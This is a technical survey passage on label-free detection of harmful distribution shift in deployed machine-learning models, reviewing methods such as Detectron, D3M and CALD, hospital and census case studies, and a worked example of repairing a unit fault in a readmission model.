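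The study evaluates these estimates by *rank correlation*, which measures whether they put datasets in the right order of difficulty. This is a weaker requirement than accuracy. If a model's true accuracy on three datasets is 60%, 70% and 80%, estimates of 85%, 90% and 95% have a perfect rank correlation but are 15 to 25 points too high. They could help an operator decide which dataset to label first, but not whether the model's risk is within tolerance.

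## Alarms for harmful shift without labels

An operator who has an estimate of the target error rate must still decide whether to act on it. Suppose the source error rate is 10%, the tolerance is 5 points and a label-free estimate puts the target error rate at 16%. If such estimates are often wrong by 3 points, acting on them would produce false alarms at an unknown rate. An alarm needs a threshold that the monitored statistic rarely crosses while the risk is within tolerance, even when operators check it after every batch, as many will.

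An alarm is in one respect easier to build than an estimate, because a rough signal is enough if it reliably rises with the risk. The false alarm rate is harder to control. Operators can calibrate a threshold on source data, but that only shows how the signal behaves when nothing has changed. The null hypothesis R_target ≤ R_source + ε also includes every benign shift, and controlling false alarms under those shifts without target labels requires a further assumption.

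### Tracking the share of high-error cases

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the labelled risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The simplest adaptation, which they call the mean detector, trains a second model to predict the first model's loss from the inputs, then puts the predicted losses in place of the true ones. This works only if the predicted losses have roughly the right size in the target. Their own method, the quantile detector, relies mainly on the order in which the second model ranks the cases:

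1. Train the second model, the *error estimator*, on labelled source data.
2. On further labelled source data, choose one cut-off for the true loss, above which a case counts as high-error, and another for the predicted loss, above which the monitor flags a case. Among pairs of cut-offs for which at most 20% of flagged cases have a low error, take the pair that catches the largest share of high-error cases.
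3. In deployment, flag cases by the second cut-off and use a confidence sequence to keep a lower bound on the share of flagged cases.
4. Subtract the share of wrongly flagged cases in the source. Raise an alarm when the result exceeds the source share of high-error cases by more than ε, after allowing for sampling error.

For example, 1,000 labelled source cases might divide like this:

| | High error | Low error | Total |
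|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 770 | 850 |

The monitor flags 120 of the 200 high-error cases, so its power is 60%. Its *false discovery proportion*, the share of flagged cases with a low error, is 30/150, or 20%. If the monitor later flags 30% of target cases, and wrongly flagged cases are still at most 3% of all target cases, then at least 27% of target cases have a high error, up from 20%.

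The guarantee depends on that "at most 3%", which is Assumption 4.1 in the paper. At every point in deployment, the share of all cases so far that are low-error but wrongly flagged by the monitor must be no larger than it was in the source. If this holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator sets in advance, as in the labelled test.

Amoukou and colleagues argue that a large violation of the assumption would require a shift aimed at cases with a low error and a high predicted error. That seems too optimistic. If the share of flagged cases doubles from 15% to 30%, and one in five flagged cases has a low error both before and after the shift, the wrongly flagged share doubles from 3% to 6%. In their experiments the assumption held only about half the time, although the excess was often below 1 percentage point when it failed. Subtracting the excess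 would restore the guarantee, but measuring it requires labels.

The test can also be slow to raise an alarm, because it compares the high-error cases it can find in the target with all those in the source. In the example, more than 23% of cases would have to be flagged before an alarm was possible, even with unlimited data and no tolerance. A second version compares only flagged high-error cases in both source and target, so their share has to rise above 12% instead of 20%. This version is more powerful, but its guarantee is weaker, because it could raise an alarm when the model was no worse if high-error cases became easier to recognise without becoming more common.

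### Weak error estimators and usable flags

Amoukou and colleagues tested the flags on house prices, bicycle hire, credit applications and a health survey. They removed most training records on one side of a feature's median, or all those in one category, so that the model would do badly on such records. They then gradually put these records back during deployment. The error estimators were poor, consistently explaining less than 30% of the variation in the true loss (R² below 0.3). Even so, the search found cut-offs with a false discovery proportion below 20% on the source data. The power of the flags ranged from 0.4 with the least accurate estimators to 0.9 with the most accurate. After the shifts, the power was similar and the false discovery proportion was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

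Whether such flags exist depends on the loss. With the 0/1 loss, a high error is a wrong prediction, so the model would have to be wrong on at least 80% of the flagged cases. In the earlier example, where a model errs on 5% of group A and 20% of group B, a flag based on group would reach at most 20%. Such flags are easier to find with a graded loss. If the loss is the distance between the predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1, a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 whatever the label. Flags can find such cases reliably, but they then respond partly to the model's uncertainty, not only to its mistakes.

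The next table gives the results of the complete alarm, using the more powerful version and a tolerance of zero.

| Experiment | Detector | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shifts, four datasets | Quantile | 83% | 11% |
| | Mean | 67% | 41% |
| Census data, other states and years | Quantile | 48% | 1.9% |
| | Mean | 1% | 19% |

The simulated comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because each detector is judged by its own standard of harm. A shift counts as harmful if the same test would have found it harmful using true labels. Of the 7,273 simulated shifts, 2,971 were harmful by the quantile standard but only 1,218 by the mean standard, so the mean detector had more benign shifts on which to raise false alarms. If the averages in the table applied to all the shifts pooled, the quantile detector would have raised alarms on about 7% of its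 benign shifts and the mean detector on about 9%.

The census experiment is closer to practice. Amoukou and colleagues trained one income classifier per state on 2014 data and applied each one to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. Each shift began at record 3,300, and the quantile detector raised its alarm at record 3,727 on average. Its alarms were very reliable, but it missed just over half of the harmful shifts. Some of those misses may have mattered little, because the tolerance was zero and even a tiny rise in error counted as harmful.

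### Rival models that disagree on the target

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) looks for rival models instead of predicting errors. Suppose a model with one input predicts class 1 for values above 5. It is always right on the source data, where values lie between 0 and 10, but all target values lie between 10 and 20. A decision tree could match the model everywhere in the source and predict class 0 above 10. An operator can't tell from the source data which of the two is right about the target, and so has reason to worry.

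Their test, Detectron, deliberately trains such rivals. Each rival has the same form as the deployed model and learns from the same labelled source data, but its loss also rewards disagreement with the deployed model on the unlabelled target records. Each disagreement is weighted 1/(n + 1) as heavily as a correct source prediction, where n is the number of target records. Disagreeing on all 50 records in a batch therefore counts for 50/51 of one correct source prediction, so source accuracy takes priority. Training also stops early if source accuracy drops by more than 5%.

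Detectron trains up to five rival models in turn, each on the target records where no earlier rival has disagreed with the original model. The test statistic is the share of target records where at least one rival disagrees with the original. To set the threshold, Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times on fresh source samples of the same size and take the 95th percentile of the results. A second version compares the *entropy* of the models' averaged predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

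On photographs, the deployed model's accuracy was higher on the records that remained after the rivals' first disagreements with it were removed, which indicates that the removed records were largely ones it had misclassified. This supports the link between disagreement and error. But Detectron needs the original training data during deployment and has to train new rivals for each batch, which can be impractical when the model is large or the records are confidential.

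In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid both requirements by sampling rivals instead of training them. Their method, D3M, gives the network a *Bayesian last layer*, which outputs a probability distribution over each record's class scores instead of one fixed set. The deployed prediction comes from the average of this distribution. To check a batch, D3M draws many sets of predictions from the distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed predictions. It raises an alarm if this rate falls in, say, the top 10% of the rates for held-out source batches.

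D3M's published implementation draws scores for each record independently, so the disagreement rate of any one set should stay close to the average probability that the model, after a temperature adjustment, gives to classes other than its prediction. The statistic is therefore probably closer to a measure of average confidence than to a search for rival models. Like other confidence estimates, it may be unreliable when the model makes confident mistakes.

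The table gives the share of target samples on which each method raised an alarm. The model's accuracy had fallen in all three cases.

| Shift | Target records | Best earlier method | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New collection of small photographs | 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| | 50 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Tumour images from other hospitals | 10 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
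| | 50 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 10 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| | 50 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Detectron's greatest advantage is with very small samples. With ten tumour images, it nearly always detected the shift, whereas the best earlier method did so less than half the time. D3M's results look similar, but it ran at a 10% false alarm rate, while the Detectron figures in the comparison by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% rate. The comparison also leaves out the stronger entropy version of Detectron. D3M's detection rate varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 on samples of 50 heart-disease records.

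### Disagreement as evidence of error

The table contains no benign shifts, so it gives no evidence about them. An alarm is selective only if harmful shifts, and no others, produce disagreement.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove that a harmful shift produces disagreement if the same rule assigns labels to inputs in the source and target, and if this rule belongs to the class of models that the test can search. If the deployed model then makes more errors on the target than on the source, the true rule is itself a rival, because it is perfectly accurate on the source and disagrees with the model more often on the target.

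The second condition can fail. Suppose the test in the one-input example can search only models with a single cut-off. Every such model that fits the source data also predicts class 1 for all values above 10, so the test finds no rival. If the true label switches back to class 0 above 15, and target values are spread evenly, the error rate rises from 0% to 50% without an alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that Detectron can miss harmful shifts if it searches an unsuitable class of models.

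A flexible class of rival models can instead cause false alarms. The decision tree disagrees with the model on every target record, even if all the true labels above 10 are class 1 and the model is still perfect. Amoukou and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the inputs move away from the source but stay on the correct side of the boundary. A rival can change its boundary to disagree with the model there without losing accuracy on the source, so the test raises a false alarm.

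Nguyen, Shui and colleagues state a condition under which disagreement would prove harm, but no actual shift can satisfy it. A rival's disagreement with the model must rise by at least 2(κ + e) from source to target, where κ is an upper limit on the total variation between the distributions and e is the models' error on the source. Disagreement between two fixed models is a single event, so its probability can't change by more than the total variation, which is at most κ. Their guarantee against false alarms doesn't establish that an alarm means harm either. It covers only shifts where no rival that is accurate on the source disagrees more with the model on the target, which excludes the harmless shift in the decision-tree example.

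The evidence on benign shifts is mixed. Amoukou and colleagues ran Detectron on the health-survey data, using 1,700 samples at each of several sizes. In samples of 2,000 records or more, it detected at least 96% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. A monitor that always raised an alarm would do about as well if about 40% of the shifts were harmful, which is roughly the highest proportion consistent with these two figures. If fewer were harmful, Detectron did better than that monitor. Amoukou and colleagues' own detector found 40% of the harmful shifts at 2,000 records and 74% at about 8,600, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false.

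This comparison may be unfair to Detectron, however. On unshifted samples of 100 and 1,000 records, it raised alarms 66% and 88% of the time. Its calibration should have kept that rate near 5%, so the calibration data and the unshifted production data probably came from different distributions.

D3M did better on hospital records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year periods. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the target data, performance clearly fell and every method detected the larger shifts. However, the test included only one benign shift at one group of hospitals, so it provides little evidence about benign shifts in general.

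### Distributional difference and harm in tabular foundation models

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues provide a broader test with their benchmark of seven harmful and seven benign shifts. The two-sample test based on the MMD raised alarms on almost all of them. They built the benchmark for CALD, a detector for *tabular foundation models*. Such a model takes a table of labelled examples together with the new records and predicts the missing labels without further training. Training a full rival for each batch, as Detectron does, would take too much computation for these models.

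CALD adjusts only the decoder, the last part of the network, for 50 short steps. The aim is to make the decoder predict the labels of a small source sample, the *anchor*, while contradicting the model's original predictions on an unlabelled batch of 128 records. If the batch resembles the anchor, these goals conflict and the loss on the anchor stays high. If the network represents the batch very differently from the anchor, the decoder can achieve both goals and the anchor loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when this loss is below the 5th percentile of the losses from 50 source batches.

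If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the probability of an alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee does not cover benign shifts or the main experiments, in which Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues used known target data to help choose the learning rate for each dataset. A fixed learning rate gave similar average results. They also prove that the anchor loss decreases when the shift is extreme enough, but they checked the theorem's condition on ten datasets and none met it.

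The next table shows how often each method raised an alarm under the benign shifts, with averages for both kinds of shift at the bottom. TabPFN and TabICL are the two foundation models. "Top probability" is a simple baseline that monitors the probability of the predicted class.

| Shift | Change in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Top probability | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
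| Adult income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | −1.5 | 8% | 13% | 22% | 34% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% | 45% | 100% |
| Census income | −3.1 | 2% | 58% | 47% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Celebrity photographs | −4.5 | 73% | 3% | 37% | 46% |
| **Average, benign** | | 53% | 43% | 55% | 83% |
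| **Average, harmful** | | 77% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

With TabICL, CALD has the best balance among the 15 baselines and two versions of CALD, but it still raises an alarm on 43% of benign batches. If harmful and benign shifts are equally common, an alarm from CALD raises the probability of harm from 50% to about 69%. An alarm from the MMD test raises it to 53%, and an alarm from the top-probability baseline raises it to 63%. The top-probability baseline therefore achieves much of CALD's improvement over the MMD test, using a signal that any classifier already provides.

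Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues summarise the results by taking the better version of CALD for each shift, which an operator couldn't do in advance. The choice matters a lot, for example on credit default and the celebrity photographs. The results also depend on the threshold for harm. Accuracy on bank marketing fell by 4.4 points, just short of the 4.8 that would count as harmful, so an operator with a stricter tolerance would welcome those alarms. A stricter tolerance wouldn't justify the alarms on diabetes readmission, where accuracy improved.

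Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues separated distributional difference from harm more directly in a controlled experiment with two synthetic classes of points in a plane. They either rotated the class boundary, which lowered the model's accuracy, or moved the points along the boundary, which left accuracy unchanged. As the rotation increased, CALD went from chance-level to perfect separation of source and target batches. CALD's output barely changed when the points moved by 0.7 standard deviations, but moves of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations triggered alarms even though they did no harm.

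They trace these false alarms to the anchor loss, which also responds when the distribution shifts among cases the model gets right. They conclude that no monitor based only on the network's internal features can track harm perfectly. They leave for future work a second signal that targets the region where the model makes mistakes.

### A concept shift with unchanged inputs

A change in the rule for assigning labels is a hard test for each of these methods. Suppose the rule changes so that, of the 1,000 cases in the first table of this section, 300 of the 770 unflagged low-error cases become high-error. The share of high-error cases rises from 20% to 50%, but the distribution of inputs does not change.

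Amoukou and colleagues' detector still flags 15% of cases and subtracts 3%, which gives a lower bound of 12%. This bound is correct but far too low to trigger an alarm. Assumption 4.1 still holds, since wrongly flagged cases are no more common than before. But the method has power only if it also keeps flagging a similar share of the high-error cases, and here that share falls from 60% (120 of 200) before the change to 24% (120 of 500) after it.

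Detectron fails for a different reason. A rival classifier that followed the new labelling rule would be ideal for detecting the shift, because it would disagree with the model on many target records. But Detectron's training discourages such a classifier because it is inaccurate on the old source labels. The remaining rivals disagree with the model as often on the target as on a fresh source sample. Ginsberg and colleagues state that Detectron assumes P(Y|X) stays fixed, and the new labelling rule violates that assumption.

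| Method | Condition that fails | Why the alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Amoukou and colleagues | Flags keep their power | The share of flagged cases is the same |
| Detectron | P(Y\|X) is unchanged | Rivals must still fit the old labels |
| D3M | The labelling rule is unchanged | The sampled predictions have the same distribution |
| CALD | Harm comes with a change in the inputs | The batch still resembles the anchor |

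CALD's null hypothesis concerns only the inputs and is true in this case, so the correct result of its test is no alarm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues list concept shift as outside the method's scope. Sampling noise can still trigger an alarm in any of the four methods, but the probability is the same as if no shift had occurred, and more unlabelled data would not raise it.

Solozobov (2026) ran this experiment on simpler monitors in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, using 1.37 million consumer loans from 11 years. The monitors tracked the distributions of the model's scores, input features, prediction entropy and confidence. Changing only the relation between label and inputs left all four readings exactly the same in every time window. This was to be expected, since none of these monitors uses target labels.

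A concept shift that coincides with a change in the inputs may trigger an alarm, but only because the inputs changed. Solozobov also applied identical feature changes with and without a change in the labels. The monitors receive the same data in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two, but a few true labels can. With the same margin and tolerance as in the earlier worked alarm, and the best possible stake, the labelled risk test would need only about 33 true labels on average to detect the rise from 20% to 50%.

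## How often detected shifts and performance losses coincide in practice

Researchers need labelled data that contain a shift to measure how often an alarm coincides with a loss of performance. Rabanser and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2018, applying ten kinds of simulated shift to images of handwritten digits and to small photographs. Their most sensitive detector compares the class probabilities that the model assigns to source and target images, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class with the Bonferroni correction. With 100 target images, it detected strong noise in 63% of trials and moderate rotations, translations and zooms in 67%, but the removal of images from one class in only 7%. With 10,000 images, it detected the noise and the moderate transformations in every trial and the removal in 70%.

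To judge whether a detected shift was harmful, or "malignant" in their terms, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell source images from target images. They obtained true labels for the images this classifier most confidently assigned to the target, then measured the model's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But accuracy on these unusual images can differ greatly from accuracy on the whole target. Suppose a model is right on 95% of normal images and 50% of corrupted ones, and 10% of target images are corrupted. Its accuracy on the whole target is 90.5%, but its accuracy on the most unusual images would be near 50%.

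Even by this strict measure, some detected shifts were harmless. In one case, the source photographs showed 100 objects from one side and the target photographs showed them from the other, but the model's accuracy did not fall. Another harmless shift was between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes look slightly different in the two sets (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), although researchers usually treat both sets as samples from one distribution.

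### Concept shift in tabular data

Most of these simulated shifts changed the images but not how labels relate to images. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets of US census and traffic records. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations. They took 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points and used Cai and colleagues' method to divide each drop between changes in the inputs and changes in P(Y|X), or concept shift. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, according to their detailed results, although their introduction gives 80%. The table shows seven examples, the last of which is a simulated covariate shift.

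| Prediction task | Source → target | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
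| High income | Younger → older people | 11.2 | 0% |

A test on inputs alone would probably still detect a shift for most of these pairs, because the populations of two states differ in many ways. But the differences it detected would explain less than half of the loss, and the flagged variables would reveal little about the rest. For the same reason, performance estimates that assume covariate shift would tend to be too optimistic. Estimates from agreement between models would also be doubtful, because they rely on a linear relation between source and target accuracy, and in the road-accident example a straight line explained only 4% of the variation in target accuracy.

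The 87.2% figure covers only pairs with a large performance loss, so it does not apply to shifts in general. Most of the pairs also compare different places, whereas a monitor usually compares one place with its own past. Liu and colleagues found that input shifts were prominent only in comparisons over time, such as 2010 to 2017. A model that stays in one place may therefore encounter less concept shift than the 87.2% figure suggests.

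With target labels, an operator can also identify which records a concept shift affects, instead of which variables. Liu and colleagues trained one income model on California and another on Puerto Rico, weighted both samples towards the inputs they share, and fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The difference was large for college-educated people in business, management and education. An operator who can collect only a few more labels could start with this group.

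### Alarms and losses in hospitals

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group near Toronto. Their alarm uses an MMD test to compare image features and model outputs between two periods, with 500 X-rays from each. It responded to the first wave of COVID-19 and to the end of that wave, both times with a delay, but the model's area under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over the 14 findings it predicts, hardly changed.

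Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. For an operator who wants to detect harm, the same result is an example of a correct shift alarm with no measured loss in performance. The stable average does not prove that the model was safe, because COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings averaged, and an average can hide a loss on one finding. When Kore and colleagues varied the share of patients from each hospital site, the averaged metrics changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

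The alarm's sensitivity also depended on which patients became more common. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until that increase reached 30%. With only 500 X-rays, it did not detect even the largest increase in male patients.

A shift alarm can still reveal a fault in how an operator measures performance. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model on a labelled sample with fixed quotas of men and women. Suppose the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, and the sample contains 90 men and 10 women, in proportion to the patient population. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the population changes to 10% men and 90% women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but a sample with the old quotas still gives 9.2%. A shift test on the patients would show that the quotas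 no longer match the population.

Small batches can produce false alarms as well as missed shifts. Many operators use the *population stability index* (PSI), which divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share in each:

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) log(q_i / p_i)

They then raise an alarm above a fixed threshold, often 0.1. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles and found frequent false alarms from this index in batches of fewer than about 200 records. These occur because a fixed threshold does not account for sampling noise. With ten equally filled bins and a very large source sample, the index for an unshifted feature would exceed 0.1 about 35% of the time in batches of 100 records, but only about 2% of the time in batches of 200.

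In other hospital studies, alarms did coincide with losses. Subasri and colleagues applied an MMD test to the outputs of their model for predicting deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. The test raised alarms when one hospital changed how many blood tests it ran for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of clotting. AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and, after the change in BNP testing, by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The reported uncertainty of about 0.03 to 0.04 comes from retraining the model five times, so it probably understates the uncertainty from small patient groups. Upgrading the troponin test at two other hospitals raised no alarm, so a change of instrument does not always noticeably alter a model's outputs.

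The choice of metric affected these results too. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but the area under its precision–recall curve fell by 0.26.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* evaluates a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected shifts in X-ray manufacturer, patient age and hospital department, and the model's AUC was lower in every shifted test set. Because none of these shifts was benign, the result does not show that the test can distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones.

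### Flagged inputs that did not explain the loss

A detected shift and a performance loss can also coincide without the flagged variables causing the loss. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for over five million patients. The score predicts hospitalisation or death within 90 days, and the main analysis counts the top tenth of patients as high-risk. Nineteen input variables shifted by at least 0.1 standard deviations between 2016 and 2020, while precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3% and false positives rose by about 18,000. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the variables they had linked to the drift, but its performance fell by just as much.

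Their figures suggest that a lower rate of death and hospital admission explains nearly all of the loss. The share of patients with one of these outcomes fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, but the score still marked a tenth of all patients as high-risk. In 2016, it found 48.4% of the patients with a bad outcome. If it had found the same share in 2020, its precision would have been 14.4%, almost exactly the observed value. Removing inputs could not reverse a loss with this cause.

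The error rate, counting both false positives and false negatives, was 10.11% of patients in both years. The shift was therefore harmful when measured by precision but not by error rate. A monitor that tracked accuracy would have missed the extra false positives, and an engineer who followed the input flags would have looked for their cause in the wrong place.

### Separating changes in features, outputs and performance

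Natural shifts usually change several things at once. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) separated these changes by making controlled alterations to chest X-rays and to the internal features of image networks. They compared an MMD alarm on the networks' internal features with one on their outputs. Across two public networks and 30 image conditions, such as blur, noise and rotation, the feature alarm went off in 97% of cases and the output alarm in 52%.

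Badea and colleagues then moved the internal features only in directions that the networks' last layer ignores, so the outputs and errors stayed the same. The feature alarm responded in all six trials and the output alarm in none. In the reverse test, they added a constant to the outputs of two other networks. The four larger additions worsened the Brier score, and the output alarm detected all of them, but the feature alarm detected none. An alarm on internal features can therefore respond to a change that has no effect on the predictions and miss one that makes them worse.

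Badea and colleagues also tested how well each signal predicts the size of the loss under a new kind of image change. The change in average predicted probabilities was the best signal for the Brier score, with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average loss from the other kinds of change. But for losses in AUROC and F1, the same signal did 63% and 74% worse than the baseline. The main experiment used networks that did not meet the team's own quality standard, and the image changes were artificial, so these rankings may not hold in hospitals.

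### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

A shift in recorded data can come from the population or from the *data pipeline*, the software that collects and prepares the model's inputs. *Validation is not enough* distinguishes the two in deployed clinical models by tracking missing inputs and delays as well as patient characteristics. Leest and colleagues use the same distinction to estimate performance. They write X for a person's true features and X\* for the recorded ones. The population determines P(X, Y), the pipeline determines P(X\*|X), and the model receives only X\*.

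In the earlier streaming example, importance weighting worked well when users became less active but poorly after a failed join between tables. Optimal transport, which copies the source labels across, had the opposite weakness, with an average error in estimating F1 of 0.05 for the failed join but 0.41 when users had really become less active. When both changes occurred together, both methods did worse than assuming that F1 had not changed. The error was 0.11 with importance weighting and 0.36 with optimal transport, compared with 0.06 under that assumption.

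Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on source data, for which the labels are known:

1. Use the pipeline's own records to find out what has changed, such as how many joins failed, how old the data are or which software version produced a value.
2. Apply the same fault to the source records. If age is missing for 60% of current users and the pipeline fills the gaps with 33, do the same to 60% of the source users.
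3. Weight the source records to match the current population, using only variables that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered, weighted records and compare its predictions with the known labels. The result is the estimate of current performance.
5. Repeat the calculation without one of the faults. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

The third step also matters for the repair gain. Suppose a fault raises the error rate among active users from 5% to 15% and doesn't affect inactive users. Repairing it lowers the overall error rate by 8 percentage points if 80% of users are active, but by only 3 points if 30% are.

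The method depends on good records of the pipeline and on source data that cover the current population. The unaffected variables must also capture the change in population, because the method assumes that the other features and the label keep the same distribution given these variables. A concept shift in the population itself violates this assumption.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on the twelve datasets of TableShift, a benchmark of population differences, and on data about subscription cancellations (churn), taxi trips and loan defaults. The population differences were already in the data, but the researchers added the pipeline faults. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for faults that changed a feature's codes, scale or limits.

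| What the estimate assumes or reproduces | TableShift | Churn | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in performance | 3.3 | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Importance weighting on all recorded features | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.9 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Pipeline fault only | 2.7 | 13.2 | 5.4 |
| Population change only | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Both changes | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Reproducing both changes gave the best estimate of accuracy on all three datasets. The advantage was less consistent for F1. Assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate on the loan data, and the combined method was still wrong by 7.6 points on average on the churn data. The combined method estimated the gain from a repair more accurately. For the same faults in the loan data, its estimates of the accuracy gain were off by 0.6 points on average, compared with 1.3 without the population weights.

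In these tests, Leest and colleagues assumed that the operator had correctly identified every fault. In a further experiment with four simultaneous faults, their estimates improved as they identified more of the faults, and identifying just one was enough to outperform importance weighting. They did not test what happens when an operator identifies the wrong fault.

### Twelve weeks of a churn model

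Leest and colleagues illustrate the method with the streaming service's cancellation model. They followed the model for twelve weeks, added five faults to the natural changes in the data, and assumed that labels arrive after 37 days.

In week 6, the most conspicuous fault was a failed join with the user profile table, which affected a substantial share of users. Repairing it would barely have improved F1, while correcting the payment method codes would have brought the largest gain.

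In week 9, correcting the unit of the money amounts was the most valuable repair. The method identified this repair but underestimated the gain. Without the population weights, the repair seemed to make the model slightly worse.

The estimate failed in week 8, when performance dropped sharply and the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. The drop also occurred in the data without the added faults, so those faults did not cause it, and its cause is unknown. Neither the pipeline records nor the weights reproduced the drop, and only the late labels could reveal it.

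### When localisation is the right tool

Localisation is most useful when the flagged variable itself needs repair, regardless of the model's current error. Examples include the compromised sensor in Kulinski and colleagues' work, a field that a failed join has filled with zeros, and a weight that a new device sends in pounds instead of kilograms. A fault that does little harm today may do more when the population changes. The wrong values can also enter the next training set or reach other models that use the same field.

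The right test depends on the kind of fault. A changed unit or a block of zeros alters the field's own distribution, so a marginal test usually detects the fault and identifies the field. Detecting replayed sensor readings requires a test of full conditionals.

Repairing data can still make a model perform worse. In week 12 of the churn case, updating the old activity data would have lowered F1 because the loss in recall outweighed the gain in precision. The old data still need correcting, but the operator should first test the model on the corrected values and may have to adjust its decision threshold.

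### From a flag to a decision

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days. The model's error rate on the source data is 10%, and the hospital tolerates up to 15%. One week, marginal tests flag two inputs, blood glucose and the code for diabetes. About 30% of glucose values are now below 30, compared with almost none before.

An engineer groups the glucose values by laboratory and finds that all the low ones come from a single site. This site has started to report in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, which makes its values 18 times smaller. The other flag arose because the hospital opened a diabetes clinic, which raised the share of patients with diabetes from 20% to 40%. Only the glucose values need repair, because the rise in patients with diabetes is not a fault.

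The hospital can correct the unit without estimating the harm, but it also has to decide what to do about the predictions it has already made. The engineer therefore takes labelled source records, divides the glucose values by 18 and measures the model's error rate with and without this change.

| Patients | Error rate, correct unit | Error rate, wrong unit |
|---|---|---|
| Without diabetes | 8% | 12% |
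| With diabetes | 18% | 48% |

With the old mix of patients, the error rate would be 10% for correct values and 19.2% for wrong ones. If 30% of values are wrong, the overall error rate would be 12.8%, which is within the tolerance. With the current mix, the rates are 12% and 26.4%, so the overall rate is 16.3%, which exceeds it. This calculation assumes that the site serves a typical mix of the hospital's patients.

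The hospital therefore converts the site's values, recalculates the affected predictions and asks staff to review the patients whose predictions change. It expects the repair to lower the error rate from 16.3% to 12%. The diabetes flag will remain because the population really has changed, but the hospital has no reason yet to replace the model if the error rate falls to 12%.

The estimate of 12% assumes that the clinic's patients are as likely to return as earlier patients with the same characteristics. The hospital can check this assumption when the outcomes arrive after 30 days, using the labelled risk test from the earlier alarm example. If the true error rate were 30%, the test would raise an alarm after about 80 outcomes. The hospital should also track patients with diabetes separately, because the model errs on 18% of them even when their glucose values are correct.
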